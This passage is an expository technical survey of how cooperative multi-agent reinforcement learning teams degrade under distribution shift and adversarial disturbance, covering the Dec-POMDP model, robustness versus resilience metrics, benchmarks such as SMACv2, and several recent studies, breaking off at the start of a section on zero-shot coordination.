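# How cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning fails under changed conditions and under attack

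## Learned teams and the ways their test conditions can differ

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make the expected return as high as possible. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once, all of which receive the same reward. In *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control in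 power networks among the promising applications, but observe that most research has stayed with simple, static and closed settings.

Outside such settings, conditions change by accident or because of an attacker, and a team that scored well in training may then do much worse. Classifying these changes requires a model of what makes up a team's conditions.

### The formal model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a tuple, which in lighter notation reads

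$$(I, S, b_0, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma)$$

with these parts:

- $I$ is the set of agents, $n$ in number.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment.
- $b_0$ is the probability distribution from which the first state of an episode comes.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
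- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$. This function is the dynamics of the environment.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
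- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

Each agent $i$ has access only to its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions, not to the state. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The policies together form the joint policy $\pi$, and the team's objective is the expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

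Amato notes that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so in practice the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the best policy, and they fit the approximation to the situations that come up in training.

### How teams learn, and where researchers test them

Most cooperative teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution, a scheme that Amato says nobody has defined formally. During training, the algorithm may use anything that helps, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that teams usually train in a simulator, which supplies the central information, and then act in the actual environment. Some difference between training and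 use is therefore almost built in. The component that had the central information is also absent during execution, and an agent in an unusual situation has no direct way to check whether its team-mates see the same thing.

Three algorithms recur throughout the literature on robustness.

In QMIX, each agent estimates the value of each of its actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a team value. The team value never falls when an individual estimate rises, so each agent's best choice is also its part of the best joint action. The agents drop the mixing network after training. Amato expects QMIX to fail when the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment.

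MADDPG suits continuous actions such as forces or steering angles. Each agent has an actor that outputs one definite action. A central critic receives every agent's observations and actions and provides the gradient used to improve the actors. During training, MADDPG adds random noise to the actions so that the agents explore.

MAPPO extends proximal policy optimisation, a single-agent method that clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. A central critic estimates the team's expected return during training, and the agents can share a single actor network.

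The test environments are mostly games. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small StarCraft II battle, sees only what is within that unit's sight range, and fights units controlled by the game's built-in program. SMACv2 randomizes unit types and start positions for every battle, and SMAX recreates the battles in a fast simulator that doesn't run StarCraft II. Experiments on all three usually report the share of battles won in place of the return.

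Overcooked puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they earn reward for each dish they deliver and lose time when they block each other. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and share a small stock of hints. In Level-Based Foraging, agents and food items on a grid each have a level, and the agents standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's. In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots carry requested shelves to a delivery point and earn reward only on delivery, so most steps earn nothing.

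### What can change between training and test

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) describe the range of conditions as a family of Dec-POMDPs, one for each value of an index $y$ that the team cannot control. The sets of states, actions and observations stay fixed across the family, while dynamics, reward and start states may vary. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do something similar for single agents but also let the observation function vary. A team has weak points that a single agent lacks, because its members depend on one another and sometimes communicate. Nearly all of these weak points correspond to elements of the Dec-POMDP tuple.

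| What changes | Where it enters the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start states and dynamics | $b_0$ and $T$ | Drones meet stronger wind than the simulator produced |
| Observations | $O$ | A sensor misplaces an obstacle |
| Messages | A channel between agents, which the plain tuple lacks | A radio link drops or delays reports |
| Actions | The joint action $\mathbf{a}$ on its way into $T$ | A motor jams, or an intruder steers one robot |
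| Identity of partners | The policy $\pi_i$ of one or more agents | A robot from another maker joins the team |
| Training data or reward | $R$, or the recorded experience, before any test | Somebody alters the logged rewards |

Some of these placings need an argument. An opponent, for instance, looks like another agent, yet in a cooperative model it belongs to the dynamics. Kim and colleagues show how to fold it in. Let $u$ be the opponent's response and $P_Y(du \mid s, y)$ its distribution in state $s$ under regime $y$. Averaging over the responses gives the dynamics that the team experiences:

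$$P^y(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \int P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, u)\, P_Y(du \mid s, y)$$

The rules of the game, $P$, stay the same, but a new opponent strategy changes $P_Y$ and therefore the consequences of every action the team has learned. This description covers an opponent whose strategy is fixed within the episode, even if that strategy reacts to the state, but not an opponent that keeps learning during play.

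A test can corrupt the agents' observations without changing the environment itself. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) does this in StarCraft II by adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75 on a normalised scale, to every enemy position that each agent observes. Such noise would mislead a single agent too, but in a team it can also make agents disagree about where the same enemy is, which matters when they should fire at the same target.

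Modellers usually include messages in the tuple by treating sending as part of an action and receiving as part of an observation. Considering messages separately is still useful, because they convey what another agent saw or intends and because an attacker can target the communication channel itself. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen, Kim and Szabo, studies attacks on this channel that falsify communication for a single victim and use gradients to find the most susceptible messages, agents and time steps.

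Disturbed actions and unfamiliar partners are harder to separate. In both cases the environment is unchanged, but one team member behaves in a way the others did not encounter in training. Kirk and colleagues point out that one could treat co-players mathematically as part of the dynamics, although the methods for coping with them tend to be quite different from those for changed dynamics. In practice, the two cases differ in the cause of the behavior. An unfamiliar partner may be competent but follow other conventions, whereas a jammed motor or an intruder gives teammates no useful convention to learn.

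Unlike all of these, tampering with the training data or the reward harms the policy before the test starts, so comparing training conditions with test conditions may not reveal the problem.

### The gap, the worst case and recovery

The plainest measure of the damage is the performance gap, the return in training conditions minus the return in test conditions:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi; \text{training}) - J(\pi; \text{test})$$

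In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), for example, a team without any robust training earned an average return of 0.366 in the nominal environment and 0.037 after a large shift in the transition probabilities, a drop of about 90%. These figures come from one coordination game, with three random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed, so they should not be taken as the typical size of the effect.

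Kirk and colleagues have several reservations about the measure. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. If the test conditions are easier than the training ones, a small gap is weak evidence of generalization. If the rewards are on different scales, the size of the gap may be meaningless. A method can also shrink the gap by lowering the training return. They recommend judging methods first by their return in specific test conditions and using the gap as a supplement, which seems right for teams too.

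"The return in test conditions" is ambiguous when there is more than one condition. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, the range of disturbances under consideration, and $J(\pi; u)$ is the return under disturbance $u$, then the average-case return is $\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}[J(\pi; u)]$ and the worst-case return is $\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; u)$. A team that earns 1 in ninety-nine conditions out of a hundred and 0 in the last has an average of 0.99 and a worst case of 0. Sampling is a poor way to find that last condition, because fifty independent random draws miss it about 60 per cent of the time. The lowest score in a sample is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

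The average is a suitable measure when disturbances arise by chance, provided that they occur about as often in the test as in the world. An attacker chooses the disturbance, and a capable one will look for whatever lowers the team's performance most. How far performance can fall depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what it can change and by how much. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in general by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, who presented the scheme, gives examples of capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model or its source code, and permission only to send queries. For teams, *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks at execution time, adds the attack vector, which describes how an attack is carried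 out.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) defines a threat model specific enough to test. The attacker picks one agent at the start of an episode, can replace that agent's actions with any others, and cannot switch agents during the episode. The paper also shows that a most harmful attacker exists against any team with fixed policies. The other agents are part of the environment from the attacker's perspective, so it can learn how to harm the team through ordinary reinforcement learning.

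Other threat models limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disturb an agent's actions by making it follow the mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is a random or hostile policy. When actions are sampled from this mixture with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the agent takes on average one action in five from $\hat{\pi}$. A claim that a team is robust means little without the budget and the number of agents it applies to, because a budget of 0.1 on every agent is a different test from a budget of 0.2 on one agent.

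Li and colleagues also object that MARL research uses "robustness" and "resilience" as if they were the same. Their illustration is a city's power grid. Sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and shifts in local demand disturb it all the time, and a robust grid keeps running through them. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out large areas. Robustness then describes how much service survives the event, and resilience how well the grid stabilises and resumes operation afterwards. Let $G^\pi_k(s, u)$ stand for the discounted rewards that the team can expect from step $k$ onwards if it is then in state $s$ and disturbance $u$ is acting, and write $\varnothing$ for no disturbance. With $u$ drawn from the uncertainty set, the two measures are

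$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[G^\pi_0(s_0, u)\big]$$

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[G^\pi_{t_u}(s_u, \varnothing)\big]$$

In the robustness formula, the episode starts in a normal state drawn from $\rho_0$ (Amato's $b_0$), and the disturbance $u$ acts throughout. In the resilience formula, the episode starts at time $t_u$ in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance has produced, and no disturbance acts after that.

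A team can have either property without the other. A team that copes with many starting positions may recover well from a shock but fail under steady noise, which keeps disrupting its finer movements. Another team performs reliably under steady noise but fails when it starts from a badly disrupted position, often because it saw few such positions in training.

The robustness formula averages return over disturbances, although most robust reinforcement learning aims at the worst case, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Because the formula gives an absolute return, a strong team that loses half its return can still score above a weak team that loses nothing. Measuring the share of return that a team keeps requires comparing its score with its undisturbed return $J(\pi)$.

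### Dependence and redundancy

How much a disturbance lowers the return depends on the task as well as on the policies. Suppose five agents each act correctly with probability 0.99, independently, and a disturbance lowers this to 0.95. If the task needs all five to act correctly, the team's probability of success falls from $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$ to $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so a drop of four percentage points per agent becomes a drop of almost eighteen for the team. If the task needs only one, the probability of failure rises from $0.01^5$, one in ten billion, to $0.05^5$, about three in ten million, which is still too small to notice. If it needs at least four, the probability of success falls from 0.999 to 0.977.

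The effect compounds over time. If all five agents must act correctly at each of ten steps, the probability of success drops from about 0.61 to 0.08. If an attacker makes one agent fail every time, the team never succeeds at a task that needs all five agents, but its chance of success at a task that needs only one of them barely changes. Both kinds of task can occur in the same environment. In Level-Based Foraging, collecting a food item may require the combined levels of all the agents or the level of only one.

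The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful for learned teams. Agents that share one network are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, and fog or a faulty map affects all of them at once. In the extreme case, where all five are right or wrong together, success falls from 0.99 to 0.95 in both tasks. The all-five task is then safer than calculated, while the any-one task loses nearly all the protection its spare agents seemed to provide.

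## Rare situations, new scenarios and changed opponents

A cooperative team can fail even when every sensor, radio link and team-mate works as it did in training. People usually call such failures poor generalisation, a term that covers three different causes. A rare situation is a start state that the training distribution $b_0$ allowed but seldom produced. A new scenario of the same task changes $b_0$, the map or the number of agents. A changed opponent or physical parameter keeps the scenario the same but alters the dynamics $T$ through a force outside the team. More training under the same conditions may fix failures in rare situations, whereas new scenarios and changed opponents require training under conditions that were missing before.

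### Failures with nothing disturbed

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for rare situations in which an undisturbed team does badly. Their teams learn by Q-learning. Each agent $i$ learns a function $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$, which estimates the return if the agent takes action $a_i$ after observing $o_i$ and chooses the best-looking actions from then on. Since all agents receive the same reward, their estimates for the same moment should roughly agree. To measure the disagreement in a state $s$, take each agent's highest estimate, $Q_i^{\max}(s) = \max_{a} Q_i(o_i(s), a)$, and add up the differences over all pairs of agents:

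$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|$$

The state has a Q-value gap if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. If one agent expects a return of 100 and its partner expects 20, one of them is probably missing something important. But two agents that observe the same state differently can disagree even if each correctly estimates the average return given what it observes.

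DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", uses the gap to choose which tests to run. A generator proposes start states, either at random or with a genetic algorithm that recombines the start positions with the lowest returns. DisQ computes $D(s)$ for each proposal and runs an episode only if there is a gap. This check needs one forward pass through each agent's network and no simulation. Gross and colleagues set the threshold $\lambda$ at the 90th percentile of $D$ over 25 trial episodes, so DisQ runs about one in ten random proposals.

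They tested the method in four small environments. In Simple Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, an agent that cannot move tells another which landmark to visit. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights while a wizard heals. The agents either share one network or each train their own. An episode counts as a failure if its return is among the lowest 5% that the same policy earns from random starts, so random testing finds failures about 5% of the time by definition (somewhat more where many episodes tie). Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes per run and was run 25 times. The table gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed, for five of the sixteen configurations.

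| Team | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Coin Collector, shared network | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

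In Speaker Listener, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. But with three agents on a shared network, neither search that used DisQ did better than plain genetic search, and the random one found fewer failures than random testing without DisQ. In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ had almost no useful information because the agents' start positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in return, compared with 7% in two-agent Simple Spread.

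Many failures also begin too late for a check of the start state to catch. Among 291 failures of the two-agent Simple Spread team with separate networks, 22% had a gap at the start, 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. Watching for gaps during the episode would help with this team, since a gap appeared at some point in 82% of failures but only 38% of other episodes. For the team with a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%, so gaps during play did not distinguish failures from other episodes. Agents in that team have identical weights and disagree only because their observations differ. The method also depends on well-trained value estimates. On some partly trained teams with a shared network, it selected failures at roughly half the rate of random testing. It does not apply directly to MAPPO, whose central critic provides no separate estimate for each agent.

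Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices, although each agent follows its own best estimate. Their experiments detect low returns, which can also come from one agent steering badly, so a low return does not prove that the agents miscoordinated. As a check, they counted collisions in Simple Spread. With separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes, so collisions are associated with failure, but more than half of the failures had none. In Speaker Listener, the listener ended nearest the wrong landmark in about 99% of failures but also in 64% of other episodes, so this error is too common to serve as a marker of failure.

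The start state may also be difficult. The penalty in Simple Spread grows with the distance between each landmark and the nearest agent, so a team that starts far from the landmarks scores badly even if it plays perfectly. Comparing each return with that of the best joint plan from the same start would remove this effect, but the study does not do this. Tests on new scenarios and new opponents have the same ambiguity, and it is harder to see there.

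### New scenarios of the same task

For several years the most popular benchmark in the field, SMAC, could not test whether a team coped with new scenarios, because every battle on a given map started from the same positions with the same units. If the start state and the dynamics are fixed, there is always an optimal joint policy that is open-loop, meaning that it ignores all observations and plays back a fixed list of actions, one for each agent at each time step. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by training MAPPO and QMIX teams whose agents received only the time step and their own identity number, and comparing them with ordinary teams.

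The open-loop teams did worse overall, but on several maps open-loop MAPPO won as often as ordinary MAPPO. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. On one of those four, six units must block a narrow corridor against twenty-four attackers. In another experiment, the researchers hid every feature of the state and the observations and tried to predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the time step alone. The error was 5–10% of the mean value for most of the episode and peaked at about 15%. A high score on SMAC is therefore weak evidence that the agents respond to what they see.

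Because SMACv2 randomises every battle, a memorised sequence of actions no longer works. It also changes the units' sight and attack ranges, which makes the units more diverse and the battles more complex. Another weakness of SMAC is that agents see so far that they share most of the relevant information. SMACv2 addresses this with an optional harder mode, in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it and the others must infer its presence from that agent's behaviour. *MUTE* (2026) describes a typical set-up with ten units from the Terran race, one of three in the game. Each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, 45% of being a Marauder and 10% of being a Medivac, which heals others. This allows 66 different team compositions. Starting positions also vary, and the team may begin the battle encircled.

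However, Kim and colleagues point out that the training and test battles in SMACv2 come from the same distribution. Each test battle is new in its details, but the team has trained on the same range of possible battles. A poor score may therefore mean that the team handles uncommon battles within that range badly, and a good score does not show that it could handle a kind of battle outside it.

SMACv2 is still hard for the standard algorithms, although the best reported results are now high. In *MAGIC* (2026), with five Protoss units a side, QMIX won 37% of battles, MAPPO 48% and the paper's own method 67%. That method won 83–98% on five of the original SMAC maps. In *GRASP* (2026), four methods won 23–58% of battles on three SMACv2 scenarios after ten million training steps, and the best method in each scenario won 49–58%. *MARL-GPT* (2026) reports win rates of 74–93% in five-against-five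 battles for a single model trained on many tasks, compared with 37–70% for three algorithms that trained on one task each.

These numbers do not give a consistent ranking. QMIX won 37% in *MAGIC* and 70% in *MARL-GPT* on nominally the same battle, with five Protoss units a side. That difference is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods. The choice of score matters too. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its method earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as many battles, and argues that return is the better measure because it is what the algorithms maximise. Someone who mainly cares about winning may reasonably disagree. It is also unclear what score a perfect team would reach, since some random draws may leave a surrounded team with no way to win.

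Changing the number of agents raises a more basic problem because a network's inputs and outputs may no longer fit the task. In SMAC and its descendants, an agent's observation has entries for each ally and enemy, and its action set includes one attack for each enemy, so a network built for five units a side does not fit a battle of ten. In the formal model, a change of team size alters the sets $I$, $A_i$ and $\Omega_i$. The family of conditions that Kim and colleagues describe keeps these sets fixed, so it excludes such changes. Attention layers avoid the mismatch because they can process a variable number of units.

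*STAIRS-Former* (2026) uses attention to learn from recorded SMACv2 battles with three, five and ten units a side, in which the teams won 40–44% of the time. Across the three races, it improved on HiSSD, the strongest of the earlier methods compared, by 14–35%, and on the weakest by 280–381%. These gains show that one policy can serve several team sizes. Because the recordings include all three sizes, the gains don't show whether the policy can play well at a new size, which is a stricter test.

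*MARL-GPT* tests transfer between scenarios more directly. The researchers trained a sequence model on recordings of one scenario and tested it on others, deliberately keeping training short. A model trained on Protoss battles had almost no success with the other races. One trained on battles of five Terran units against six won 38.8% of those battles and 44.4% of battles between five Zerg units a side, perhaps because similar tactics, such as surrounding the enemy, work for both races. The team was outnumbered in the Terran battles but not in the Zerg ones, so the training-to-test gap of minus 5.6 points probably reflects an easier task as well as successful transfer.

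Researchers have studied map changes less in this setting. They do vary kitchen layouts in Overcooked, but mainly to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

### Changed opponents and physical conditions

Kim and colleagues keep the scenario fixed and vary the regime $y$, which stays the same throughout an episode. Their exogenous Dec-POMDP adds a division of the state into two parts, $S_t = (S_t^{\mathrm{d}}, S_t^{\mathrm{r}})$. The team's current action directly updates $S^{\mathrm{d}}$, while the opponent or the environment mainly updates $S^{\mathrm{r}}$. In a SMAX battle, $S^{\mathrm{d}}$ contains the allies' positions, their weapon cooldowns and the enemies' health, and $S^{\mathrm{r}}$ contains the enemies' positions, their cooldowns and the allies' health. Formally, the division must satisfy

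$$I(S_{t+1}^{\mathrm{r}}; A_t \mid S_t, Y_t) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{r}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(S_{t+1}^{\mathrm{d}}; Y_t \mid S_t, A_t) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{d}}$$

where $A_t$ is the joint action, $Y_t$ is the opponent's response or the regime itself, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{r}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{d}}$ are small constants. The conditional mutual information $I(X; Z \mid W)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $W$. The left-hand condition therefore means that the team's action reveals almost nothing about the opponent's part of the next state. The team can still influence that part with a delay: an ally moves, and one step later the enemy turns to follow it.

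The experiments use scripted opponents that differ in whether they shoot, whom they attack, whether they stick with a target, and how they move and choose a destination. These options combine into 63 opponents, which makes 189 regimes with three starting distances between the teams. Each method trained for ten million steps on 3, 10 or 30 regimes and then faced 3, 5 or 10 unseen ones. The table gives average win rates in per cent over five battle scenarios with eight training runs each, first on the training regimes and then on the unseen ones.

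| Method | 3 training regimes | 10 training regimes | 30 training regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 |
| MAPPO with context inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 |

Kim and colleagues summarise the result for MAPPO and QMIX as a fall from about 60% to roughly 20%. This fits the experiments with 10 and 30 training regimes, but with 3 regimes MAPPO lost only nine points and QMIX only two.

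Context inference trains a network to compress each agent's history into a summary of the current regime, so that the agents can work out which regime they are in. It raised MAPPO's win rate on unseen regimes by about seven points with 10 training regimes and by one point with 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team can recognise a regime and still not know how to respond to it.

Their own method, LEICA, adds a reward during training for actions that change the state in ways that influence the opponent. It works in four steps:

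1. It sorts the features of the state into $S^{\mathrm{d}}$ and $S^{\mathrm{r}}$. To do so automatically, it replaces one agent's action with another in a learned predictor and checks which features change.
2. It trains two more predictors per agent, one for each part of the state. Both use summaries of the agent's own history.
3. It gives each feature of $S^{\mathrm{d}}$ a weight. Early in training, the weight depends mostly on how strongly the feature affects the predicted next value of $S^{\mathrm{r}}$. Later, it depends mostly on how strongly the feature affects the critic's estimate of the return.
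4. It predicts how much the agent's action changes each feature of $S^{\mathrm{d}}$, and subtracts the average change under the agent's current policy. The agent receives the weighted sum of these differences, multiplied by 0.03, on top of the team reward.

If $w$ is the vector of weights and $\Delta_t^i$ the vector of differences for agent $i$, the agent learns from the reward $r_t + \lambda \langle w, \Delta_t^i \rangle$, where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the extra reward. After training, the agents no longer need the predictors, and each acts on its own history.

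With 10 training regimes, LEICA won 55% of battles in unseen regimes, 35 points more than MAPPO. It also won 22 points more in the training regimes, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from better learning in general and one third from a narrower gap between training and unseen regimes. That gap is still 21 points, and it is 30 points with 30 training regimes. The extra reward seems to account for most of the improvement, because a version with the history summaries but without this reward won only 28% of battles in unseen regimes. How the state is divided also matters, because randomly swapping half the features between the two parts lowered the win rate in unseen regimes to 23%, close to plain MAPPO's.

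Kim and colleagues also applied the same framework to physical changes, using simulated robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents. They varied motor strength, target speed and a wind that depends on the robot's velocity. Training used motor strengths from 0.90 to 1.10 times the normal value, and two of the three test conditions lay just outside that range, at 0.85 and 1.15. LEICA earned higher returns than MAPPO on all three robot tasks, in both training and test conditions. Some of the differences between a simulator and real hardware are of this kind, although they can rarely be described so neatly with a few parameters.

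### Harder task or failure to generalise?

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in unseen regimes to overfitting, meaning that the team has learned habits that suit only its training opponents. But a team would also win less often if the unseen opponents were simply stronger. To separate the explanations, let $\pi_A$ be a team trained on regimes $A$ and $\pi_B$ a team trained on the test regimes $B$, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. Then

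$$J(\pi_A; A) - J(\pi_A; B) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi_A; A) - J(\pi_B; B)\big]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi_B; B) - J(\pi_A; B)\big]}_{\text{failure to generalise}}$$

Here $J$ can be the win rate. With 10 training regimes, MAPPO's win rate dropped by 34 points. If a MAPPO team trained directly on the five test regimes won 50% of its games there, about 4 points of the drop would reflect difficulty and 30 would reflect a failure to generalise. If it won 25%, about 29 points would reflect difficulty and 5 would reflect a failure to generalise.

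The paper contains no such control, which would need careful design. A team trained on five regimes can specialise more than one trained on ten, so both sets should be the same size. If the test opponents are so strong that a new team hardly ever wins, it may fail to learn at all, and a third team trained on both sets would help to detect that. It would also help to test $\pi_B$ on $A$, because if $\pi_B$ does better on these unfamiliar regimes than on its own, $A$ is probably easier.

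The published list of regimes gives some reason to suspect that the training regimes are easier than the test regimes. Of the 10 training regimes, one has opponents that never shoot and three have opponents that move at random. None of the five test regimes has either. With 30 training regimes, half of the training set falls into one of these groups, but only one of the ten test regimes does. If MAPPO won every battle in the four presumably easy regimes, its average of 53.7% across all ten would imply a win rate of about 23% in the other six, only slightly above the 19.7% it achieved in unseen regimes. This is an extreme assumption, since opponents that move at random can still shoot. If MAPPO were certain to win only against the opponents that never shoot, it would average 49% in the other nine regimes, and most of the drop would remain unexplained. Win rates for each regime would show how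 much the mix of regimes matters.

The pattern across the three experiments is also hard to explain by overfitting alone. More varied training should reduce overfitting, yet MAPPO's drop grew from 9 points with 3 training regimes to 34 with 10 and 36 with 30. In the smallest experiment, all the opponents shoot, none moves at random, and the starting distance is always the same. The training and test sets may therefore be closer in difficulty, but they are also more alike in general, which would make generalisation easier.

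In a further experiment, MAPPO's win rate in unseen regimes rose sharply as opponents were weakened by random actions. It was 24% when opponents replaced 10% of their actions with random ones, 55% at 20% and 93% at 40%. These results call for caution because, with 10% random actions, MAPPO's win rate on the training regimes was only 28%, far below its 54% against undisturbed opponents, and the paper does not explain why.

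However, LEICA won 55% of battles in the same five test regimes where MAPPO won 20%, so a team can do better than MAPPO against those opponents after that amount of training. Overfitting plausibly explains a good part of MAPPO's drop, but its share is unknown because no one has tested how well MAPPO does after training against them.

### Groups that continue to learn

The teams discussed so far stopped learning before the test. If the agents can go on learning after a change, working together may help them to recover. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, define a group's resilience through the share of its reward that it retains. Let $M$ be the original environment, $M'$ a changed one, $\delta(M, M')$ the distance between them and $\mathcal{U}$ the group's total discounted reward. A group is $C_K$-resilient in expectation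 if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}(M') \mid \delta(M, M') \le K\,\big] \ge C_K \cdot \mathcal{U}(M)$$

The distance adds up the differences in rewards and transition probabilities over all states. The change stays in place while the agents learn, so the measure concerns adaptation. It differs from resilience as Li and colleagues use the term, which means that a fixed policy recovers after the disturbance has ended.

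The researchers used three environments: a taxi service, an orchard in which overharvesting slows regrowth, and a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river. After 100,000 episodes, they added walls, changed the agents' starting positions, or moved the passengers and apples. Some groups of agents could not communicate, while others used one of four communication schemes. In one scheme, agents broadcast the experiences that differed most from their expectations so that the others could learn from them.

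After the largest changes, groups without communication retained on average 6% of their reward in Cleanup, 25% in the orchard and 27% in the taxi service. The best-performing scheme in Cleanup, in which agents learned signals that reduce the whole group's prediction errors, retained 27%, 36% and 34%. All four communication schemes did better than no communication in all three environments after changes of this size. The difference is clearest in Cleanup, because in the other two environments the standard deviations, from 0.11 to 0.17, are about as large as the differences between the averages, and each average comes from eight repetitions. A later version of the study, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (Shraga, Azran and colleagues, 2025), maintains the hypothesis that collaborating agents adapt better.

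The harder-task objection is weaker here because every group faced changes drawn in the same way, so a difference between groups cannot come from one having systematically harder environments. Keren and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the retained share, that a group can score as highly resilient if it does nothing useful before the change. This weakness does not explain the result in Cleanup, where the communicating group also earned about three times as much before the change.

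The experiment does not establish that cooperation itself helps. The agents earned individual rewards, and broadcasting gives each agent more data to learn from, which could speed up recovery even among agents with no common goal. Even the communicating groups lost between 62% and 85% of their original reward after the largest changes.

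## Unfamiliar partners

An agent may fail when paired with a partner that learned separately, even if the map, opponents and physics are the same as in training. The partner might be a robot from another manufacturer, a second copy of the same program trained from a different random seed, or a person. Such partners are competent and pursue the same reward, but they may have learned to divide the work differently.

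Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. In the narrow version, the designers agree on a training algorithm and then train their agents separately. In the broad version, usually called ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be a human or an agent produced by any algorithm. The narrow version is easier to test because it needs only repeated training runs.

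### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose a designer trains a two-player team $S$ times with the same program and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the random exploration. Run $i$ produces a joint policy $\pi_i = (\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2)$, one policy for each seat. In slightly simplified notation, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the average scores as

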